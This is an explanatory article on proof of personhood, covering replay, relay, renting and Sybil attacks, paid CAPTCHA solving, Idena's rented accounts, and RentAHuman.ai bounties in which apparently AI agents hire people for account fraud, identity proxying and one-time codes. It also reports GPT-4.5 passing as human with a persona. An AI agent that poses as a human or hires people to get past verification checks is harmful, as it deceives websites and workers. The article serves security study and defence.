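# Replay attacks against proof of personhood in an internet full of AI agents

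## Proof of personhood, replay and relay

Proof of personhood is a check that a human being is behind an online account or request, such as the picture puzzles on web forms. Stricter schemes also try to establish that the person is unique, so that nobody can appear twice. Other schemes use a video selfie, a fingerprint, an iris scan or a credential, which is a digitally signed statement about its holder. An issuer, such as a state or a company, checks a person once and gives them the credential. The holder later shows it to a verifier, which is the site, app or person that decides whether to accept it.

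Website owners have used such checks for decades against spam and ticket-buying scripts. The checks matter more now because of AI agents. An AI agent is software driven by an AI model that acts online by itself, for example by browsing, filling in forms or buying things. To a website, its visits can look much like a person's.

Bots, or automated programs of every sort, made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites that figure alongside one from the French security company Thales, which put bots at 53% of traffic. Cloudflare's figure covers requests for HTML, the documents that make up web pages, while Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) covers all the web traffic that Thales observed in 2025, of which 40% came from malicious bots and 13%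 from harmless ones such as search-engine crawlers. Thales sells protection for places such as logins and checkouts, where bots concentrate, as TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) explains.

Bots are a minority when requests of every kind are counted, not only those for web pages. TechnologyChecker's own reading of Cloudflare's data puts their share at about 35% in the third quarter of 2026. A likely reason is that a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while many bots fetch only the page. People also still spend more time online than bots, as Tom's Hardware noted in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). And a bot may well be making a request on a person's behalf. In IBM's *The web’s top user?* (2026), the researcher Sandi Besen gives the example of someone who asks a research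 agent one question, which leads it to run something like 20 searches. These percentages therefore don't measure how many bots are posing as people, but they do mean that a website can no longer assume a visitor is human.

Conversation is no longer a reliable test either. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. Interrogators chatted by text for five minutes with a human and an AI system at once, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, they picked the same model in 36% of its games, and they picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. Most interrogators made small talk. Those who said something bizarre or tried to override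 the model's instructions did best, but few did either. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped.

*Who are you?* (2026) stresses that the result depends heavily on the prompt. It also cites a larger and simpler game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner. Players who faced a bot recognised it only 60% of the time. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so newer models could probably exceed 73%.

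### Five things a check may try to establish

"Prove you are human" can mean several things. To block spam, a comment form needs any human. An online vote needs a unique human, because each ballot must come from a different person. A bank restoring a customer's access to an account needs the same human as before. An exam supervisor needs a human who is present at the desk during the exam. A company interviewing a job applicant by video needs a human acting for themselves, not lending their face or name to someone else.

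A site can easily have proof of one of these five things without the others. A person with ten phone numbers can truthfully show ten times that a human is present. A bank may know that a customer is the same person as last year without knowing whether that customer holds a second account under another name. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) leaves one such gap deliberately. It proposes that a site learn only that some person with a state identity document vouches for each visitor's browser. The proof does not show that this person is the one reading, and the design lets a program fetch pages within its owner's quota. Whether that is a flaw depends on which of the five things the site needs.

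### Alice signs a message

Suppose a ticket site wants to check that Alice is present, and her phone can make digital signatures. The phone stores a secret number called a private key, and anyone may know the matching public key. The phone uses the private key and a message to compute a signature, a code that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

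A replay attack reuses a proof, or a recording of a person, that was genuine when first made. Suppose Alice signs the message "I am here" and a site admits her. An attacker, Mallory, copies the message and its signature in transit, and the next day Mallory's software sends both to the site. The signature is still valid because signatures don't expire unless someone builds in an expiry date, so Mallory doesn't need to break any cryptography.

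A site can stop a recorded signature from being reused by sending a nonce, a random number used once. The site sends Alice 58213 and she signs "I am here, 58213". Tomorrow the number will be different, so today's signature won't work. A check in which the verifier sends a new question and judges the answer is called challenge-response. It prevents replay as long as the numbers never repeat and nobody can predict them.

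Mallory can get around the nonce with a relay attack, which passes a live challenge to a real person elsewhere and returns that person's genuine answer. Mallory's software asks the ticket site for admission, receives a fresh nonce, and immediately passes it to Alice, who is signing in to a game that Mallory runs. Her phone signs the nonce, and Mallory returns the signature to the ticket site as if it were Mallory's own. The site accepts it because the nonce establishes only that somebody with Alice's key replied just now, not who asked her to.

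Binding closes part of that gap by tying a proof to one verifier, session, device key or person, so that it is invalid elsewhere. If Alice's phone adds the address of the site it is connected to, she signs "I am here, 58213, for the game", and the ticket site rejects it. The address has to be inside the signed message, and the phone has to read it for itself instead of trusting what Alice or Mallory types. It is not enough for Alice to know whom she is dealing with. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) report in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* that many people had proposed mutual identification, in which each side proves its identity to the other, as a defence against relays, but that it adds no protection because the go-betweens can still forward the challenges and the answers.

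Binding does not stop every relay. Mallory may persuade Alice to approve a genuine request from the ticket site that Alice wrongly believes she made. Binding also needs a device to do the signing, because a solved puzzle, a face held up to a camera or a sentence spoken into a phone carries no address that a verifier could check.

Now Mallory pays Alice. At her own phone, Alice receives a fresh nonce, knows which site sent it, signs it with the correct address using her own key, and lets Mallory's software in. This is renting, in which a holder knowingly lets someone else, or someone else's software, use their proof, usually for pay. Freshness and binding don't prevent it because they protect Alice's answer from misuse by others, and here Alice is misusing it herself. The site wrongly believes that she is acting for herself, but the signed message doesn't include that claim. Adding it wouldn't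 solve the problem, since Alice could sign it falsely.

This kind of trade is old. Porcelli notes that by 2010 a market was reselling human labour to solve web puzzles for as little as one dollar per thousand. Delegation is a related but honest practice, in which a holder openly authorises an agent to act for them within stated limits. Delegation and renting can work identically, with someone else's software using Alice's key, but in delegation the verifier knows about the arrangement and accepts it.

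### Two grandmasters and a passport

The relay has a precedent in a chess joke. A novice plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the novice gets either two draws or a win and a loss without needing to understand a single move. Bengio and colleagues compare their attack to this game and point readers to Roger Zelazny's story *Unicorn Variations*.

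In the 1980s, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way for people to identify themselves by zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond that. For example, Alice can show that she knows a secret key without revealing the key.

Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, a paper for the CRYPTO conference of 1987, set out the scheme as a passport. A country publishes a large number *n*, the product of two primes that it keeps secret. It turns Alice's name and description into a number *m* and gives her a secret *s* such that *s*² = *m* (mod *n*), which means that *s*² and *m* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Without the primes, finding *s* is infeasible. At the border:

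1. Alice picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *r*² (mod *n*).
2. The border officer's machine replies with a random bit *e*, either 0 or 1.
3. Alice's device sends *a* = *r* if the bit was 0, or *a* = *r* × *s* if it was 1.
4. The machine checks that *a*² = *t* (mod *n*) in the first case, or that *a*² = *t* × *m* (mod *n*) in the second.

An impostor can choose *t* to prepare for either bit, but not both, since anyone with correct answers to both could divide one by the other and get *s*. Each round therefore catches an impostor half the time, and the chance of surviving twenty rounds is less than one in a million. The officer learns nothing about *s*, because the random *r* masks it. A recording of the exchange is useless for replay, because the bits will differ next time. It also proves nothing, since anyone who picks the bits in advance can write a convincing transcript without knowing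 *s*.

The scheme resists replay about as well as any scheme can. Shamir told the New York Times that he could go to a Mafia-owned store "a million successive times" and its owners still could not pass themselves off as him. Desmedt and colleagues answered with a scenario in which a diner pays at a restaurant with a dishonest owner while the owner's accomplice, across town, is choosing a diamond. The jeweller's machine sends its challenges to the accomplice's card, which forwards them by radio to the restaurant. The diner's card answers them as if they were part of the dinner payment, and the answers travel back. The jeweller correctly verifies the diner's identity but hands the diamond to the accomplice. Desmedt and colleagues called this the mafia fraud, after Shamir's remark. Bengio and colleagues add that the fraud, which is a relay rather than a replay, has to happen in real time because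 the answers are "worthless for further use" once the exchange ends.

The same papers also covered people who willingly let others impersonate them. Suppose Brigitte cannot get a visa. Alice sells Brigitte her secret, and Brigitte crosses the border as Alice. Alice also gains an alibi, because border records will place her abroad. Desmedt and colleagues liken the risk she takes to Russian roulette, because Brigitte can commit a crime under Alice's name and nobody will believe Alice's explanation. They conclude that the protocol identifies the secret and not the individual.

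The remedies that Bengio and colleagues discuss are limited. A tamper-proof card that hides the secret even from its owner, Alice, stops her from copying the secret, but she can still rent out the card. A metal box that blocks radio signals while the card answers stops the relay, but only in shops that have one. Very frequent identity checks would make renting impractical, but they say that such a police state would be unacceptable in many countries.

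A reliable check of the body would work better. If a verifier can compare the person at the counter with Alice's recorded description and never err, Alice's secret is no use to Brigitte, and the protocol becomes unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues make this argument on the explicit assumption that the check is 100% accurate and impersonation never succeeds. They warn that if this assumption fails, the protection is "illusory" and dangerous to anyone who relies on it. Even a perfect comparison is enough only in person, because over the internet Mallory can pay Alice to show her own face to the camera on his behalf.

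### What timing can prove

Relaying takes time, so another defence is distance bounding, in which the verifier sends a rapid series of challenges and measures how long each answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if an answer arrives after a time *T*, the device that gave it was at most *cT*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of one microsecond means the device is within 150 metres. Stefan Brands and David Chaum designed the first such protocol, building on a suggestion by Desmedt.

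Measuring distance by response time requires almost instantaneous answers, typically single bits from dedicated hardware, because a microsecond's delay in the card's own processing looks the same as another 150 metres of distance. Ordinary time limits are too loose to prevent relays. ISO 14443, the standard for contactless cards, lets a card extend its reply time to almost five seconds, long enough for a relay over thousands of kilometres. On the open internet, a millisecond of ordinary network delay makes the estimate uncertain by 150 kilometres. Timing a person's answers can't establish how far away they are, because people need seconds to read a question and light circles the Earth more than seven times in one second.

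Where it works, distance bounding proves that a device able to give the right answers was nearby, but not that its owner was holding it. If Alice rents her phone to Mallory, the phone will pass the check while Mallory carries it.

Cryptographers have also tried to prevent terrorist fraud, in which a distant key holder coaches an accomplice standing next to the verifier. According to Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, Brands and Chaum left that case open. Bussard and Bagga's extension links the fast answers to the holder's private key, so that effective coaching would reveal the key. This deters holders who value their key, but Desmedt and colleagues had already noted that the frauds they described extend to anyone who regards losing the secret as a minor matter. By that reasoning, a key that opens Alice's bank account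 is safe, but a key that shows only that she is human may be worth so little to her that she may as well sell it.

### One person, many accounts

Nothing so far limits how many people Alice can pretend to be. Her phone can hold a thousand keys, each of which will answer fresh challenges for the right site. When one party appears as many separate people, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, and the standard result on it dates from 2002. John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, considered a network in which participants know one another only through messages, and asked how any of them could tell that two identities belong to two separate parties. With no central authority to vouch for them, the only direct evidence is a task that a single party could not manage alone, such as a computation that uses up a whole machine. He then proved four limits on that approach:

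- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities (rounded down).
- If the checks do not all happen at the same moment, one attacker can present any number of identities, by passing one check, freeing the resources and passing the next.
- If participants accept newcomers on the word of *q* existing members, then *q* colluding attackers can admit as many false identities as they please.
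- If honest participants run their checks at different times and accept newcomers on the word of *q* members, even the weakest attacker can obtain one identity for every *q* honest participants. With 1,000 participants and *q* = 10, that makes 100.

Douceur's reasoning about computers applies fairly directly to people. A web puzzle tests for a resource, a few seconds of human attention. One person can solve a puzzle, open an account, and then solve another, which is an example of the second limit. Making everyone solve puzzles at the same moment would prevent this, unless somebody hires helpers or uses puzzle-solving software. Then ρ is larger than one again, and with AI agents it can be very large.

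The remaining option is an authority that gives each person one identity. Douceur showed why one is needed, though not how it could tell that an applicant has never applied before. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process, which is costly at scale. Desmedt and colleagues had earlier noted that even if people could register only at birth, parents might persuade a doctor to issue two birth certificates, so uniqueness ultimately depends on trust.

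An authority that can identify everyone could also track them, a problem that cryptographers partly address with nullifiers. A nullifier is a code that a device computes from a credential and a context, such as a website or an election. The same credential in the same context always yields the same code, so a second use is immediately detectable. The code does not name the holder, and codes from different contexts do not match. Personhood credentials, which each issuer limits to one per person, can use nullifiers in this way. Porcelli gives the example of Alice, who reads three sites. Each site can count her once, but none can tell that she also reads the other two. Adding up the three audiences therefore counts her three times, and nobody can correct this error without linking the sites.

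Nullifiers don't stop Alice from renting out her credential. If she lets Mallory's software use it at the ticket site, the site receives one valid code, just as if she had come herself. But she has only one code there, so the site will refuse a second account. Mallory has to find and pay another person for each additional account.

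## CAPTCHA puzzles and the people paid to solve them

The puzzles on ordinary web forms check only that some human is present, so one hired helper can solve them all day and open many accounts for Mallory. Such a puzzle is usually called a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Luis von Ahn and his colleagues introduced the word in 2000 for a test that a computer can generate and mark, and that people solve easily but computers do not. In early CAPTCHAs, visitors typed out distorted letters. In newer ones, they pick out pictures, drag a puzzle piece into place or turn an object the right way up. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found Google's version, reCAPTCHA, on 68 of them.

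A CAPTCHA assumes that people can do something software cannot, and that whoever solves the puzzle is the visitor requesting access. Hired solvers made the second assumption unreliable years before software became good at the puzzles.

### How a solved puzzle becomes a token

With reCAPTCHA, Google sets the puzzle and checks the answer. When Alice passes, Google gives her browser a token, a long code that stands for one passed test. Her browser sends the token to the website with her form, and the website's server asks Google whether the token is valid. According to Google's developer page *Verifying the user's response*, each token lasts two minutes and works for only one verification, "to prevent replay attacks".

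These two rules serve the same purpose as the nonce in Alice's signed message. If Mallory copies her token and submits it after she does, Google rejects it because the site has already verified it. If he intercepts the token and saves it for the evening, it will have expired. Saving her answer to the puzzle doesn't help him either, because the next visitor gets a different puzzle.

Now suppose Mallory's software opens the form, receives a fresh puzzle and passes it to a paid stranger, who solves it as any visitor would. The resulting token is new and unused, and a human did solve the puzzle, so Google has nothing false to detect.

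### A dollar per thousand

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this trade as customers and as workers. For about five months they sent puzzles from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA to eight commercial solving services. They also signed up to solve puzzles for pay. To avoid helping anyone break into a website, they relayed each puzzle they received back to the same service as a paying customer and submitted the answer it returned.

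Retail prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles, but the more expensive services were not much faster or more accurate. The most expensive service had a median response time of 9.4 seconds, and one of the cheapest had 9.6. At seven of the eight services, between 86% and 89% of answers were correct. The median answer across all the services took 14 seconds, well within the two minutes that a reCAPTCHA token lasts today.

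Wages had fallen quickly. Advertisements in 2007 offered workers as much as $10 per thousand puzzles, but a typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008 and $0.75 by 2010, when some workers earned only $0.50. Motoyama and colleagues found that recruiters were shifting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. At 14 seconds a puzzle, the 2010 rates come to between 13 and 19 cents for an hour of uninterrupted work, or somewhat more if the 14 seconds included waiting time.

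Human labor was so cheap that software could hardly compete. One program that Motoyama and colleagues tested solved 30% of older reCAPTCHA puzzles and 18% of newer ones, while people solved 75% to 90%. A website could also change its puzzles whenever a program became too good at them, forcing the programmer to start again. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a program that costs $10,000 to write and answers 30% of puzzles correctly. To beat workers at $0.50 per thousand, it would have to produce 20 million correct answers, or about 65 million attempts, before the website changed the puzzle. The owner of one solving service, whom they call Mr. E, had tried automation and told them it was "a big waste of time".

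They concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as a price. It deters an attacker only if a solution costs more than the attacker can make from getting in. A tenth of a cent per solution might put off someone whose spam earns almost nothing per message, but not someone opening e-mail accounts to resell.

Some solvers don't know they are solving for someone else. An attacker who runs a popular website can show its visitors another site's puzzles, much as Mallory's game passed a nonce to Alice. Motoyama and colleagues thought this played little part in the market, because visitors would find the puzzles annoying and leave. A paid worker stays and can solve one puzzle after another. Idena, a network that pays its participants, tries to prevent this by testing everyone at once.

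### When software caught up

Motoyama and colleagues allowed that a technological breakthrough might one day make software the better choice. For distorted text it arrived within a few years. By 2014, automated tools were reading such text with more than 99% accuracy, as Searles and colleagues note. They had 1,400 paid participants solve ten puzzles each and compared the results with published attacks by other researchers:

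| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: correct | Software: seconds | Software: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, ticking a box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, choosing pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, a rival picture test | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Slider | 28–30 | not known | 5.3 | 96% |

Software was at least as accurate as people wherever the two could be compared, although it was no faster on reCAPTCHA's pictures. A test that software passes more often than people do no longer serves its original purpose. The comparison is rough, because the software results come from separate experiments, and the human figure for distorted text measures how often participants agreed with each other rather than how often they were right.

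By 2026, puzzles had largely stopped working against paid solvers. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial solver services on websites they had built. The services passed the puzzle-based defences 100% of the time. Such services mix human workers with AI, so a buyer may not know which supplied an answer.

The same services averaged only 23% against reCAPTCHA v3, a score-based check. This kind of check observes the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background, without setting a puzzle, and returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more trustworthy visitors. The website chooses the score below which it will refuse someone or ask for more proof. Ousat and colleagues also examined the front pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of four common defences on 35,786 of them. Of those sites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3. Many sites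 put their checks only on sign-up or payment pages, so the true number of sites using these defences is higher.

The 23% doesn't mean that score-based checks are safe against AI agents. Ousat and colleagues found that the weak point has moved from the puzzle to the account and browser that the check already trusts. They recommend tying that trust to a device or account that its owner cannot hand over, which is a form of binding, and treating a solved puzzle as weak evidence. Their results come from their own test sites and one desktop browser. Google keeps its scoring method secret and may change it, so outsiders can't be sure why a visitor gets a particular score.

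Google has been moving away from puzzles, and in April 2026 it made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Fraud Defense. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, describes silent background checks for most visitors and separate rules for AI agents, including agents that identify themselves. When traffic looks suspicious, a website can show a QR code to bring a human into the process. Zhen says the aim is to make automated fraud "economically unviable", the same standard that Motoyama and colleagues applied in 2010. By that standard, the QR code works if hiring a person to respond to it costs more than the fraud brings in.

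In the summer of 2026 Google was also testing a check that uses the visitor's webcam. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) reports that it analyses video of a hand making gestures such as a wave. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) says that it maps 21 points on the hand, and that testers got past it with a stock photo, which is a replay of a real hand. Google may well fix that before a wider release, but Mallory could still hire someone to make the gestures live.

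### RentAHuman.ai

RentAHuman.ai, which opened in February 2026, sells almost any kind of work, unlike the solving services of 2010, which sold only one. Its owners built it so that AI agents could hire people. A customer posts a task, called a bounty, and the platform holds the payment until a worker finishes. People can post through the website, and software can post through an API, an interface for requests from other programs, or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

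Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every bounty that was publicly visible on 20 February 2026. There were 303, of which 99 had come through the two programmatic channels. Two people independently judged whether each bounty was relevant to security and sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. Their agreement was high on both questions, at 0.86 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The classes were as follows:

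| Class of abuse | Bounties | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier with location data attached |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening new e-mail accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following a given account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |
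| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Login codes | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time codes |

Mehta and Deshkumar give a median price of $25 per worker, which covers every bounty on the site, including harmless ones, except two joke offers of about a million dollars. Most abusive tasks paid less than $25 per worker. The total cost can still be high because a single bounty can hire many people. One account-fraud bounty had room for 100 workers, and one social media bounty had room for 500.

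Reconnaissance, the largest class, has little to do with proof of personhood. Seven bounties in this class asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another request that the coders counted as security-relevant was to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

Other classes matter more here because the hired person supplies what a check looks for. Workers who open e-mail accounts for a stranger can pass any CAPTCHA along the way because they are human. The CAPTCHA correctly shows that a person was present, but that person won't be the one using the account. The identity-proxy bounties defeat the stricter requirement that a human be acting for themselves. One offered a native English speaker $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours to impersonate someone else in every interview and then in daily work conversations.

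The request for help with login codes is the closest to a relay attack. A website sends a one-time code to a particular person's phone, and the code is useful to someone else only if it reaches them before it expires. That bounty drew 79 applications, but it was only one of 303 posts, so it is weak evidence of a regular trade in such codes on the platform.

It is also uncertain how many of the posters were AI agents. Some programmatic posts look automated. One account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some posts told workers to send their results to an address that only the poster's own computer could reach. But as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge, a person can use an API directly or supervise an AI model that does. An agent can also use the ordinary website through a browser, and they would have counted it as a person. The figure of 99 is therefore the number of bounties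 posted programmatically, not the number posted by autonomous agents. Workers had even less information, because 300 of the 303 bounties carried the label "human". Like the websites, they could not tell whether they were dealing with a person.

The snapshot covers only the platform's first two weeks, and 57% of the bounties date from launch week. Most of them had not led to any recorded work. Only 37 had the status "completed", and for 35 of these the platform showed no hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent in a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. The data are therefore better evidence of what people and programs were trying to buy in February 2026 than of what they received.

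The totals also don't fully agree. The class counts add up to 35, with two bounties counted in two classes, but a later part of the study refers to 51 abusive bounties. Depending on the count, about 11% to 17% of the bounties were abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from 2011 and 2012 which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring people, involved abuse such as creating accounts and solving CAPTCHAs. The studies may have defined abuse differently, but the comparison gives no reason to think that a marketplace for AI agents attracts an unusual share of it. However, a program can now find and brief a worker for almost any task without a person having to negotiate.

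Screening the posts could help. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that looked for things like requests to create accounts. The rules flagged 52 bounties, only one of which was harmless. But they wrote the rules after reading the same 303 bounties, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, compared with the 539,000 registered workers it reported in its first two weeks. Neither number measures how many people have done a job there.

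### What honest visitors pay

Honest visitors solve CAPTCHAs for free. Searles and colleagues measured a median of 3.7 seconds for people who only had to tick reCAPTCHA's box, but the picture puzzles usually took between 15 and 32 seconds. Older people were slower by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. People also got faster with practice. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) timed the same people repeatedly on reCAPTCHA v2 and found that the first attempt at the checkbox was 35% slower than the tenth.

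Laboratory conditions probably make the delay look shorter than it is. Searles and colleagues told half of their participants that the study was about CAPTCHAs and the other half that it was about creating accounts. The second group took 26.7% longer on average. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants quit early, even though that meant losing their pay. Those who thought they were creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit, but they also had more forms to fill in, so the puzzles may not have been the only reason.

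Some people cannot solve the puzzles at all. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the web standards body W3C, describes the main types of puzzle and the people each one shuts out. Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a page, but it cannot read a picture of distorted letters. A written description of the picture would give the answer to bots as well. Dyslexic people may see the letters but still fail to make them out. Simple sums shut out people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, and many puzzles assume that the visitor reads English.

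Many sites offer a sound recording as an alternative, which is no use to someone who is both deaf and blind. Even people who hear well struggle, because the designers distort the speech to confuse software. In an early test of Hotmail's recordings, none of the four listeners, all with good hearing, could understand them. Listeners also can't study a sound as they can a picture, and if they miss one word they may have to start again with a new recording. Yet researchers at the University of Maryland solved reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles 90% of the time with Google's own speech recognition. W3C concludes that CAPTCHAs without a usable alternative "fail to properly recognize users with disabilities as human".

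W3C's editors welcome score-based checks in principle because they remove the task, but object to the data that such checks need. Even the "I'm not a robot" box of reCAPTCHA v2 collected mouse movements, the browser's language and plugins, and every cookie that Google had placed in the browser in the past six months. The editors expect reCAPTCHA v3 to trust people who are logged in to a Google service in another tab, which would give Google still more information about where they go online. This data collection matters particularly to disabled people, who often want to decide for themselves whether to reveal a disability.

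Withholding this data by blocking cookies or browsing in a private window can lower reCAPTCHA v2's confidence in a visitor and bring back the traditional puzzle. Disabled people find this part of the test hardest. Some users of assistive technology who then asked for the audio version got a message saying that their computer may be sending automated queries. Anonymous tokens, which let a person solve one puzzle and skip many later ones, would reduce both tracking and the number of puzzles.

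The choice of phone can also shut people out. In 2026 Google began requiring a recent version of Google Play Services, its background software, for reCAPTCHA on Android phones. Most Android phones already have it, but McNeal points out that the requirement is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS or another version of Android without Google's software.

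## Idena: simultaneous tests and rented accounts

Idena is a blockchain, a record of accounts and payments that many separate computers maintain in place of a bank. It tests all its users at the same time. The anonymous team that started it in October 2018 wanted every account to belong to a different person, without asking anyone for a name, a document or a body scan. Each person who passed the test would have one account, one vote on changes to the network and one share of the new coins it issued.

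### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena's puzzles are called flips. A participant sees the same four pictures in two different orders and chooses the order that tells a story. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows one in which the correct order runs from flour to batter to frying dough to pancakes. Participants make the flips themselves by finding four pictures that tell a story involving two random words supplied by the software. Nobody submits an answer key, so if at least two thirds of the people who later judge a flip choose the same order, it counts as correct. Otherwise the network discards the flip.

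Every one to three weeks, all participants take the test at the same hour, with less than two minutes for six flips. According to Idena's *FAQ*, they need 60% on the day and an average of 75% over their last ten tests. A half-hour session follows, mainly to settle the correct answers. People who keep failing or missing tests lose their accounts.

Replay is of little use against this test. Flips stay encrypted until the test begins, and each one goes to at most four people in the timed session, so a saved answer is unlikely to be needed again. Two of each flip's four pictures also stay hidden afterwards, which makes it harder to collect old flips to train AI.

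The shared starting time is meant to address the second of Douceur's limits, that one person can pass several checks one after another. Someone busy with six flips can't solve six more for a second account, though a few unusually fast people may have managed two accounts, and very few may have managed three. The evidence for this is anecdotal. The fixed hour is inconvenient for some, since a test at 15:00 Universal Time starts at eight in the morning in San Francisco and at midnight in Tokyo. People whose disabilities prevent them from solving the flips can't join, although Idena hopes that somebody will develop an alternative, such as flips made of sounds.

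The team had considered hired workers, and argued that an attacker would have to coordinate many people during the same two minutes and that workers might prefer to spend those minutes on their own accounts.

### What an account earned

Idena paid people in its own coin, which they could exchange for ordinary money. Half of the new coins went to people who passed the test and made good flips. The other half went to people who kept a computer running as a node, which helps maintain the blockchain. Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account's earnings per round ranged from $1.60 to $98, with a median of $14.

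Idena also tried to stop people from selling their accounts. Whoever has an account's private key controls the account, and a seller can always keep a copy. Idena locked up 20% of each account's earnings as a stake and released it only when the owner closed the account. A seller could therefore take the buyer's money, then close the account and collect the stake, so nobody had much reason to buy. But this deterrent works only if the participant has the key.

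### Operators and their workers

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces Idena's history from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman own its coins. This is a reason to be cautious about their statement that no bots got through in this period. There is less reason to doubt their main findings, which are embarrassing for the project.

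The first sign of trouble was that many accounts were sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that one program held all their keys. The team then found altered versions of the Idena app that hid the key from the person taking the test. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the tests for pay in local currency. An Indonesian operator later had about 1,400 accounts. A video from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part, though it isn't clear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

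Ohlhaver and colleagues call these participants puppets and distinguish those who never knew their account had a key from those who had seen the key but didn't know what it was for. Unlike Alice, neither group was knowingly renting out a proof. They knew they were solving puzzles for money, but many probably didn't know they were opening accounts that could earn coins and vote.

Nobody has published what the operators paid. Ohlhaver and colleagues assume local wages, with medians of $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. At those rates, half an hour of work would cost an operator about 36 cents in Indonesia or $1.09 in Russia, while the median reward was $14. The operator also had to pay for the node and exchange the reward into local currency, which some participants may have been glad to leave to someone else. One Russian operator said that people who learned how the system worked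 sometimes came back.

Idena couldn't easily ban the pools, because operators could have hidden them better. In March 2021 it instead let accounts join a pool openly and share one node, in return for giving up their separate votes. Ohlhaver and colleagues express the effect on an operator's profit in two formulas. Let *a* be the number of accounts, *c* the reward for the test, *m* the reward for running a node, *t* the cost of a participant's time and *n* the cost of a node:

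- Before the change, profit = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*).
- After the change, profit = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*.

An operator with 500 accounts now needed one node instead of 500. Idena later put the price of renting a computer to run a node at $7 to $10 a month, so the change would cut the operator's monthly bill from at least $3,500 to $10 or less. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022.

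### Twenty-three operators

Open pools also made the network easier to study. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the public transactions of all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator held the participants' keys. These signs included accounts joining or leaving a pool at the same moment or one straight after another, operators keeping all the earnings, and accounts handing over coins they had earned before they joined, when the operator had done nothing for them. All 31 pools showed such signs, although two didn't fit every part of the pattern. The researchers then looked for payments between pools and counted pools with financial ties as one entity, which left 23.

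In May 2022 the network looked like this (the rows overlap, because the largest operators also ran large pools):

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 entities | at least 40% | 48% |
| The largest three of them | 19% | 24% |

The 23 made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities. That figure appears to count a pool of a thousand people as one entity, so it isn't a share of participants. The largest three were the Russian operator, the Indonesian operator and a network whose owner is unknown.

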